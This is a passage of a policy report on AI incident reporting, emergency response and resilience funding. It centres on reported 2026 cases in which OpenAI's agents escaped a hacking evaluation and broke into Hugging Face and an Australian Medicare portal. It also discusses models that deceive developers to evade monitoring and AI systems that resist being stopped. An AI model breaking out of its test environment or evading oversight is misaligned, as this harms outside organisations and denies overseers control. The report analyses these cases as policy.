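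If the attacker had used an open-weight model on a rented computer, no developer would have had matching records. AI's role in a biological attack would be even harder to establish. Scientists could sequence the pathogen, but the sequence wouldn't show whether the attacker had asked a model for advice. Police would need the attacker's devices or account history.

Early accounts also contain mistakes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, traces how Hugging Face corrected how long it said the attack lasted and what data it said was involved. On 30 July the company also corrected what it had said about third parties, because the maintainers of the test OpenAI was running had played no part. Dubach considers the caution of the first notice appropriate to what the company knew. A database that copied only that notice would still contain the errors.

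Investigators may know that someone used a model but not whether it changed the outcome. A fraudster who writes with a chatbot might have written much the same email without it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere, and harm to which the model "did not materially contribute". A developer therefore has to estimate what would have happened without its model before it knows whether some incidents count under the law.

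Victims can protect themselves before they know who is responsible, as Hugging Face did when it stopped the attack. But only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it didn't know that it needed to.

### What developers have to report

SB 53 is already in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both also define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of these events:

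- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

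The table compares the duties, using the text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and of the final New York law in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
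| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the recipient does with it | Must review it; may pass it to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government | Must review it; may pass it to other government bodies |
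| First annual summary | Due January 2027 | Due from January 2028 |

A developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents too, though neither office has to review what they send. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report, and up to $3 million for each later one. Under the reporting provisions in both laws, officials can read a report and pass it on, but they can't order a developer to stop a model.

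Outsiders will learn little from individual reports because both states exempt them from public records requests. California can send the reports to legislators, but those copies may leave out whatever the company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). The annual summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more fully, and publishing some details would help attackers. But if only two or three incidents qualify in a year, an anonymous summary may be too vague for other companies to learn from.

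Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the EU AI Act to give the European AI Office information that would also be useful to American officials. Article 78(5) of the Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries if both sides have agreed on how to protect it.

#### A breach that didn't count

Just after the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. OpenAI's agents had got round its controls, but perhaps by using every available means rather than by deceiving anyone. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a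 real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services agreed with the conclusion at a hearing on 10 August, saying the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these incidents triggered the law, SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was publicly asking California to strengthen it.

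Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to know the answers before they report, though reports are meant to help find them. They would make developers report any unexpected event that reveals advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, or a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. They would also cover models a company uses only internally, since these are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. Officials could adjust the rules as they learned which events matter, and demand further details after a serious incident.

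This would produce many more reports that need to be read. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine routine incidents into periodic, anonymised reports, and send a simple notice first while they are still dealing with an emergency. They also warn that badly designed disclosure duties could backfire. If a company has to disclose only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to assess less carefully.

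### Two incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches show how long each stage of reporting can take. Dates for Medicare are Australian.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June (18 June in the US) |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's part | 21 July | 24 September |
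| 72 hours after OpenAI's discovery | 23 July | 15 August |
| 15 days after OpenAI's discovery | 4 August | 27 August |

Once OpenAI understood what had happened at Hugging Face, it told the company the same day and the public the next, well within the time that either law would have allowed. The delay came earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes a security alert on 27 June about agents in the same kind of evaluation. Staff investigated and advised that the run didn't have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, they took the affected system offline, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

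Neither law would have penalised that delay, because both count the reporting deadline from when the developer discovers an incident. A company that rarely checks its records therefore gets more time to report. The laws could instead require developers to search their records regularly for signs that a model has reached outside systems, and to report what they searched as well as what they found.

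The first public details came mainly from the victim, Hugging Face, which published a long technical reconstruction on 27 July, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). In its full report on 26 August, OpenAI answered several questions that Arnold and Llerena had said the legal minimum would leave open, including how the company detected the breach and what warnings it had missed.

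#### The Medicare delay

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 83 days after the break-in, or 84 if one counts from the American date. The agency took the portal offline five days later, on 15 September. The 88 days from break-in to shutdown divide as follows:

*up to 54 days until OpenAI documented the incident + at least 29 days until it told the victim + 5 days until the agency closed the portal = 88 days*

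The incident almost certainly didn't qualify for reporting under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have missed California's deadline by 14 days and New York's by 26. A report made on time would still have gone to a state office in America, and neither law's reporting duties require a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into.

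Regulators can often wait for a careful analysis, but victims need to be told quickly. Arnold and Llerena think incidents like the Hugging Face breach may not need to be reported to government very quickly. But for those 83 days, the owner of the Medicare portal didn't know it had a security flaw that anyone else could have found. A better rule would set a short deadline for telling the victim and a longer one for explaining the incident to officials.

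Australia's government was also slow at some stages. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, in an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff read it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and began checking the flaw on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed it, rated the incident "low" in impact and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute were not told until 19 September. An official explained that the agency had concentrated on verifying the flaw and checking for further damage. That was a reasonable priority for a minor breach, but it would have been a poor one if the same agent had been entering other government systems.

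The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian news report relaying Australia's ABC, reports that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these. The government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in reporting and enforcement law and to examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, which government sources thought unlikely. The government also planned to pass AI safety legislation in 2027.

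### What an emergency response needs

The Medicare case was an unplanned test of several things a government would need in a worse emergency, including a lead agency that everyone knows to call. Australia had a cyber coordinator, an intelligence agency and an AI Safety Institute, but Services Australia handled the first days mostly alone. The American pandemic exercise of 2019 also revealed confusion over which agency was in charge. A simple rule that could help is to send any report that an AI agent has entered a government system to one named office within hours, however minor it looks.

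Governments and developers also need to be able to reach each other. On 17 September, the Signals Directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, but the call was set for five days later. New York's law will require every large developer to name three contacts for government inquiries, so that officials can try someone else if the first doesn't answer, but it doesn't require those contacts to be available at night. Developers need named contacts in government too, or their warnings may end up in a public inbox.

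Someone must then have the authority to act. Services Australia could close its own portal, but no Australian agency could switch off a model running in California. OpenAI could, but its response to the Hugging Face breach shows that stopping a model can take days. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the family of research models involved was shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A company therefore needs an up-to-date list of where its models are running before an emergency starts.

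Rehearsals are an inexpensive way to expose such problems. Organisers could send a realistic warning to a public inbox before a weekend and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it. They could also ask a developer to find and stop every copy of a chosen model. Planning for AI emergencies is still at an early stage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) finds that most of the directly relevant work appeared within the past year, including proposals from the research organisations RAND and Apollo and a study of gaps in the UK government's arrangements. These are mainly frameworks and plans, so they can't show how well a government would perform.

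#### When the response does harm

Gruetzemacher considers extreme cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very costly. He distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which a system resists attempts to stop it. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic stops that people can quickly reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For systems that resist, he recommends that officials escalate step by step, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and data centres and, at the extreme, the power supply. Officials would have to keep these measures in place until they had removed the threat, because it could otherwise start again.

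Such measures could do enormous damage. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause supply chains to collapse, and that a power cut would endanger people who depend on life-support equipment. Officials would have to decide quickly whether the danger justified this. If one counts only average costs, a shutdown is worthwhile when

*chance that the threat is real > cost of the shutdown / damage it would prevent*

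Suppose a national network shutdown costs £2 billion a day and would prevent £20 billion of damage if the threat is real. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if officials think the chance that the threat is real is above 10%. If backup systems and local stocks of food and medicine halve the cost, the threshold falls to 5%. A circuit-breaker that stops the network for only an hour costs about £83 million, which lowers the threshold to 0.4%, as long as an hour is enough to end the incident.

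This is a good argument for preparing hospitals, food suppliers and power companies to work through a shutdown, which would also help them in an ordinary cyberattack or storm. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to authorise a necessary shutdown if they know the country can cope. But a lower threshold means more false alarms. If officials acted whenever the chance reached 5%, as many as 19 out of 20 shutdowns could be unnecessary, and the public might not tolerate many of them. Officials therefore need a quick way to check whether a threat is real. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw in its portal, even though OpenAI had described it.

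## Who pays for resilience and how its measures are tested

Hospitals, food suppliers and power companies would have to buy much of the equipment a country needs to get through a network shutdown, but everyone else would share the benefit. With most resilience measures, the buyer pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so society ends up with less protection than would be worth having.

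### Why too little gets bought

Suppose a wastewater sequencing site costs £500,000 a year, and its warnings are worth an average of £100,000 a year to each of 20 cities. Together the cities would gain £2 million a year, but no city would gain enough to justify paying for the site alone, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the same problem with scientific datasets. Some datasets of great public value may never be created because no single institution has enough incentive or money.

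Success is also hard to see. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, an official who serves for five years has about a 90% chance of leaving before one starts. Any money she spent on masks will then look wasted, and few people will notice if she spent none. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, is using a memoir of the campaign against smallpox as a guidebook. That campaign's success was easier to see than his programme's would be, because people knew what smallpox did and could see it disappear.

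The companies that create the risk don't bear most of the cost of the resulting harm. For example, a developer might be able to spend £10 million on a measure that prevents £50 million of expected harm. If it would have to pay for only a tenth of that harm, the measure would save it £5 million, so it would have no financial reason to go ahead, even though the net benefit to society would be £40 million.

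### Taxes, lawsuits, insurance and levies

Governments can solve the first problem by taxing everyone who benefits. The European Union planned to spend €6 billion from 2022 to 2027 through HERA, its health emergency authority. A 2021 American infrastructure law provided $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. But public budgets are vulnerable to cuts between emergencies, as the cancelled American mRNA projects showed, and public spending doesn't change a developer's incentives.

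Liability changes developers' incentives, because a court can make a developer pay for more of the harm. It works poorly when nobody can show whose model an attacker used, or whether the model made a difference. It also fails when the damage exceeds the developer's assets. A developer with £5 billion in assets can't lose more than that, even if its model contributes to £100 billion of harm. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the larger risk, so the developer would pay for that risk while it still had the money.

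Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. Insurers have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careful ones less, but they struggle when many customers suffer losses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a £1 million loss in a year. The average total loss is £10 million, and if the losses are independent, the total will almost always be below £20 million. If all 1,000 run the same vulnerable software, the average is unchanged, but the insurer may face a 1% chance of owing £1 billion. It would have to hold far more money in reserve or exclude the events for which people most need cover.

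A levy doesn't require proof of who caused what. The American fund for cleaning up oil spills was built largely on a tax on each barrel of oil, and it can pay when nobody can identify the polluter or the polluter can't afford the bill. If AI developers had a combined annual revenue of $50 billion, a 1% levy on it would raise $500 million a year, as much as CEPI is seeking for vaccine preparedness. But a flat levy doesn't reward developers for being careful, and it would collect little from a developer that gives its model away.

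These remedies work best together, because a levy or general taxation can pay for shared defences such as disease monitoring, while liability gives each developer a reason to reduce the risk from its own models. For now, much of the new money for AI resilience is voluntary, and a large part of it comes from AI companies or from a foundation that owns a quarter of an AI company.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

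When OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in 2025, its non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. At the end of that year, the Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), called the Foundation the largest charity in the United States.

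The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away very little of its wealth. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it paid out about $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it paid out about $41 million, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. Nearly all of the 2025 money went to 208 non-profits under a scheme for community organisations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the $25 billion pledge for health research and AI resilience had no timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. At that rate, the pledge would take up to 25 years to fulfil.

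At the start of June, Zaremba wrote that the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By then the Foundation had announced $100 million for research on Alzheimer's and $250 million for work on AI's economic effects. His priorities make sense given why resilience is undersupplied. In cybersecurity he wants to help organisations that can't afford to protect themselves, since large companies can pay for their own defences. In biology he favours measures that work against any pathogen, which have few commercial buyers.

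One recipient, SecureBio, is to get $17.2 million to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. If an outbreak doubled every 3.5 days, as in the wastewater example, it would be almost nine times smaller when the alarm came. The money is also meant to raise sequencing to an average of 80 billion read pairs a week and extend the nasal swab programme to three more cities. Most of the extra speed should come from better transport, automation and data processing, so the plan doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. SecureBio says protecting a whole country would cost significantly more, and it hopes the project will show governments and other funders what a larger system would cost and deliver.

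### Credits and cash

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab backed by up to £300 million, one third of it public money. The Cabinet Office lists £100 million from OpenAI in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research have promised to collaborate but have not stated the monetary value of their contributions.

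The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, modelled partly on the AI Security Institute. It will work with the national health, animal health and defence laboratories, and with the medicines regulator on rules for drugs designed by AI. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the government named no director, site or start date and didn't say how long the £100 million has to last. That would be a large budget for a new laboratory over two years, but over ten it comes to £10 million a year.

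OpenAI made a similar offer in September, when it committed $1 billion to help organisations that run essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI will provide this as subsidised access to its tools, training and technical support. The first recipients will include American water utilities, grid operators, local governments and community banks. In a smaller scheme, OpenAI shared $1 million among 14 organisations and offered each up to $1 million in credits, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. One recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is working out how experts can legally share information about AI-related biological threats across borders.

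| Programme | Money | Credits, access and support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation grant to SecureBio | $17.2 million | None announced |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, from the government | Up to £200 million, from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| OpenAI's programme for essential services | None announced | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's grants to 14 organisations | $1 million in total | Up to $14 million in total |

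Credits are worth less than the same amount of cash to most recipients, and they cost the donor less. If OpenAI spends 40p on computing for every £1 it charges, a gift of £100 million in credits costs it £40 million. A lab can use credits to analyse sequences or design proteins, but not to pay a technician or buy a freezer. SecureBio's laboratory had capacity for more than 80 samples a week but ran well below that because it couldn't afford enough disposable parts and chemicals for sequencing, which credits can't buy either.

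Access to a restricted model can still be valuable, because a laboratory may be unable to buy it at any price. The value of the UK lab's credits will depend largely on whether its £100 million of public money can pay for enough people and experiments to make use of them.

### Depending on the companies

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the value of its OpenAI shares. If one of the company's models caused a disaster, those shares could lose much of their value just when demand for the Foundation's grants was highest. The Foundation could reduce this risk by selling shares early and setting the proceeds aside for resilience. Its board also overlaps heavily with the company's, so many of the same people oversee both the business that creates AI risks and the charity that pays to reduce them. Observers may reasonably doubt that the Foundation's board would fund work that threatened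 the company's growth.

Recipients face a conflict of interest too. SecureBio's AI team evaluates models from OpenAI and its competitors, often for a fee from the developer. SecureBio may spend the Foundation's grant only on disease detection, which has separate leadership and budgets, and the grant places no limits on what anyone there may publish. In April, while the grant was pending, the AI team released a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave away the same information by answering a closely related one. This is good evidence that the prospect of money didn't silence the team. A gradual shift towards milder wording would be much harder to detect, and the risk grows with the size of the grant, which is more than five times what Open Philanthropy gave for sequencing in 2025.

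A funder can distance itself from recipients by letting someone else choose them. OpenAI did this when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects get money, so researchers have less reason to please it. But the Institute also tests OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's gift was about a fifth of the fund, which is worth more than £27 million.

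Other funders give recipients an alternative, though their grants tend to be smaller. Biosecurity grants from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, include $570,000 for SecureBio's early warning work and $2.3 million for the drug company Exscientia to develop a potential antiviral. The Hewlett Foundation has given $3.4 million to researchers at the University of Virginia and elsewhere to study whether AI models' benchmark scores reflect what the models can do in a real biology laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Outside funding is helpful here because AI companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

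### Measuring a country's resilience

Funders need to know where a country is weak before deciding what to pay for. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by researchers from Oxford, GitHub, Microsoft and the UK's AI Security Institute, is an attempt to identify a country's weaknesses in dealing with advanced AI.

Assessors first choose a place, usually a country, and a type of risk. They then consider the country's coping capacity, its adaptive capacity (which here includes deeper changes to institutions) and its vulnerability, meaning background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe.

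None of these can be measured directly, so the assessors choose indicators as proxies. The table lists the main indicators suggested for chemical and biological attacks.

| Heading | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Population health, ordinary hospital capacity, population density and movement, extremist groups, availability of weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Emergency plans, specialist training for medics and responders, stockpiles of medical countermeasures |
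| Adaptive capacity | Screening of DNA orders, equipment standards, sharing of threat information, long-term health planning, AI-assisted disease monitoring |

People who measure resilience collect data from official statistics, questionnaires for local officials or outside experts, or both, and report the results as scores or as descriptions such as "high readiness".

The framework's designers tried it on Australia using public data. On biological and chemical risks, they concluded that the country could benefit from larger stockpiles, more reliable supply chains, screening of purchases and better training. They didn't calculate an overall score. They had no definition of adequate resilience to compare Australia with, and much of their data came from international rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. Some of the data was also out of date.

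An overall score can hide the most important weaknesses. Suppose one country has a 90% chance of detecting an outbreak in time and a 10% chance of responding well once it has. A second country has a 50% chance of each. Both average 50%, but the first will do both only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for the second. If every step is necessary, assessors should look at the weakest one.

Indicators can also miss ordinary failures. An assessor who checked only whether Australia had the right agencies would not have foreseen that OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal would sit unread. Exercises and direct tests are better at finding such failures. SecureBio plans to test its detection system from sample to result for different classes of virus, and to pay outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade it.

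### What COVID-19 did to preparedness scores

For biological risks, the Australian assessment relied partly on the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In 2019 the index ranked the United States first out of 195 countries. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared this and other measures of preparedness with COVID-19 outcomes in 177 countries up to September 2021. High scores were not meaningfully associated with lower infection rates, or with a lower chance of dying once infected. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

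The index did better in a later analysis, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), which adjusted for the ages of each country's population and for deaths that governments had failed to report. With these adjustments, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths.

The corrections are reasonable. COVID-19 was much deadlier for old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries, and rich countries also count deaths more completely. If a well-prepared country loses 200 people per 100,000 and records 95% of the deaths, it reports 190. A poorly prepared one that loses 400 and records 30% reports 120, so it appears to have done better. But the team included people who produce the index, and the team chose the corrections after seeing how badly the uncorrected scores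 performed in the pandemic, so the next pandemic would be a fairer test.

Both results are reason for caution about scoring resilience to AI. Even for pandemics, which have a long history and good data, researchers disagreed about whether the scores had meant anything. The framework's designers call it a preliminary input to wider assessments and acknowledge that they haven't yet justified their choice of indicators. They could start by adding trust, which isn't among the indicators they list for biological attacks.

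### Trials of single measures

A single measure is easier to test than a whole country's resilience. Some of the clearest results come from efforts to protect people from AI-written persuasion and faked images, because researchers can test these protections online with thousands of volunteers.

Many governments want AI-generated content to carry a label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told some participants that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how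 far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

The labels therefore informed readers but did not make them less open to persuasion. Readers weren't necessarily being irrational, since a sound argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. A label might matter more when the message is false or the reader already distrusts AI companies. In practice, someone running a deceptive campaign would leave the label off, so labelling would probably protect people even less than the experiment suggests.

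Warnings about tailored advertising have also worked poorly. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that political advertisements matched to the viewer's personality remained more persuasive than mismatched ones, even when the researchers warned people about the targeting. Like the label, the warning gave people accurate information about the message but no way to resist it.

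Training has done better, at least with images. *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans. The lessons were written tips on the signs of a fake, pictures showing those signs, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI generates images. They improved people's ability to tell fake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points. People also continued to trust real images, which matters because making them suspicious of everything would help them catch more fakes but would also do harm by leading them to doubt real images.

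If 60% of untrained people would spot a particular fake, a gain of 13 points would still leave more than a quarter fooled. The benefit may also fade as image generators improve. A lesson about misshapen hands doesn't help people spot images from a model that draws hands correctly, so teachers would need to retest their material whenever a much better generator appeared.

Such trials are still rare for the measures that receive most of the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested". OpenAI could run a trial as part of its $1 billion programme. It can't reach every water utility at once, so it could choose at random which ones get help first and compare them with those still waiting. If 2% of utilities suffered a serious break-in each year and the help halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 utilities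 in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. They could learn something from far fewer utilities by measuring how quickly each one installs urgent patches.

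## How resilience compares with prevention

A government that knew exactly how well each resilience measure worked would still have to decide how to divide its spending between those measures and keeping dangerous capabilities away from attackers. The best division depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how capable AI systems will become.

### A model of expected harm

For the misuse of a single AI capability,

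*expected harm = chance that the capability reaches a willing attacker × chance that the attacker tries to use it × chance that the attempt succeeds × damage if it does*

Prevention mainly lowers the first two factors, and resilience the last two. Suppose the three chances are 50%, 20% and 10%, and a successful attack would do £100 billion of damage. The expected harm is then £1 billion. The table shows what happens if prevention cuts the first chance by 90%, to 5%, and resilience halves the damage.

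| Measures in place | Expected harm | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1 billion | 100% |
| Resilience only | £500 million | 50% |
| Prevention only | £100 million | 10% |
| Both | £50 million | 5% |

The better prevention works, the less resilience adds, and vice versa. Resilience saves £500 million on its own but only £50 million once prevention is in place. Prevention saves £900 million on its own and £450 million after resilience. A £200 million resilience programme would therefore be worth its cost without prevention, but not with prevention already in place, unless it had other benefits.

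Halving any factor halves the expected harm, so the next money is best spent on whichever factor is cheapest to halve. The first improvements are often the cheapest. For example, a company can stop casual misuse with a filter, but stopping a foreign state from stealing the model is much harder. This usually favours spending some money on both prevention and resilience.

Uncertainty about how well prevention works can also favour spending on both prevention and resilience. If a government thinks prevention is equally likely to remove 90% or 50% of the harm, resilience would save either £50 million or £250 million, an average of £150 million. A government that assumed 90% would expect resilience to save only £50 million, and would turn down a £100 million programme that was worth having.

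Suppose prevention stops nine attacks in ten, and resilience makes half of all attacks harmless. If the two fail independently, 5% of attacks do damage. If resilience always fails against the attacks that get past prevention, 10% do damage, the same as with prevention alone. Both could fail together if a model were far more capable than its tests suggested, because the developer would release it too freely and defenders would have no warning. Masks and offline backups are useful protection in that case because they don't depend on anyone having judged the model correctly.

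### Where the main writers stand

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should put resilience first. They don't believe anyone can put meaningful probabilities into a calculation like the one above, because there is no record of similar past events and no precise theory from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

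Early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers pass that test. Releasing open-weight models and encouraging competition between developers may not. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the last two measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue both cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, argues that restriction shouldn't be the main defence because it "relies on a single chokepoint". The paper still accepts some restrictions. It says testing models before release could give defenders time, and it treats export controls on AI chips as a modest intervention.

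The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, answers their doubts about probabilities in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, yet that is no reason to ignore the danger. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats an uncertain risk as zero, but it is less effective against people who prefer policies that work under many assumptions.

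Bernardi and colleagues see resilience as a complement to prevention, as does Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that when the parts of a complex system affect one another quickly, some failures will combine in ways its designers never imagined, however many safety devices they add. Because AI agents bring unpredictable behaviour into systems that already have this problem, Jackson considers prevention necessary but insufficient, though he deliberately leaves the most extreme scenarios aside.

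He also argues that resilience could help a country compete. Suppose the leading country gains £100 billion a year from AI and loses £98 billion to AI incidents. A rival starts five years later with the same gains but 5% lower losses. The rival nets £6.9 billion a year to the leader's £2 billion, so its cumulative net gain overtakes the leader's about seven years after the leader began. But the rival catches up this quickly only if incidents consume nearly all the gains. If the leader lost £10 billion a year, the rival would overtake it about 900 years after the leader began.

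Others would put prevention or slower development first. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company would build defensive systems and, where necessary, refrain from training more powerful models even if others did not. He thinks no lab has solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

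In *AI #178*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz insists more strongly on alignment. Responding to the news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, he agrees that supervision and containment belong in a defence in depth. But he thinks a developer must also fix a model that will commit serious crimes to finish a trivial task, if necessary by restarting its training. He expects more capable models to become better at hiding what they do.

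These positions overlap in practice. Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, also signed the petition and still calls alignment "critical". The deeper disagreement is about whether AI will remain a tool that people misuse or become an adversary itself.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offence-defence balance in a given field is how hard and costly attack is compared with defence. Narayanan and Kapoor think it largely determines how much harm AI misuse will do. Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, but an attacker can use it at once.

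Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better tools for finding software flaws have tended to favour defenders. One example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual input to other software until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Even so, in the early years of the internet, worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

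The slow patching of 2026 is a reason to be less confident than they are. A tool that finds flaws helps defenders only if they can fix those flaws. A fix may have to wait for a volunteer to review it, and an attacker can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

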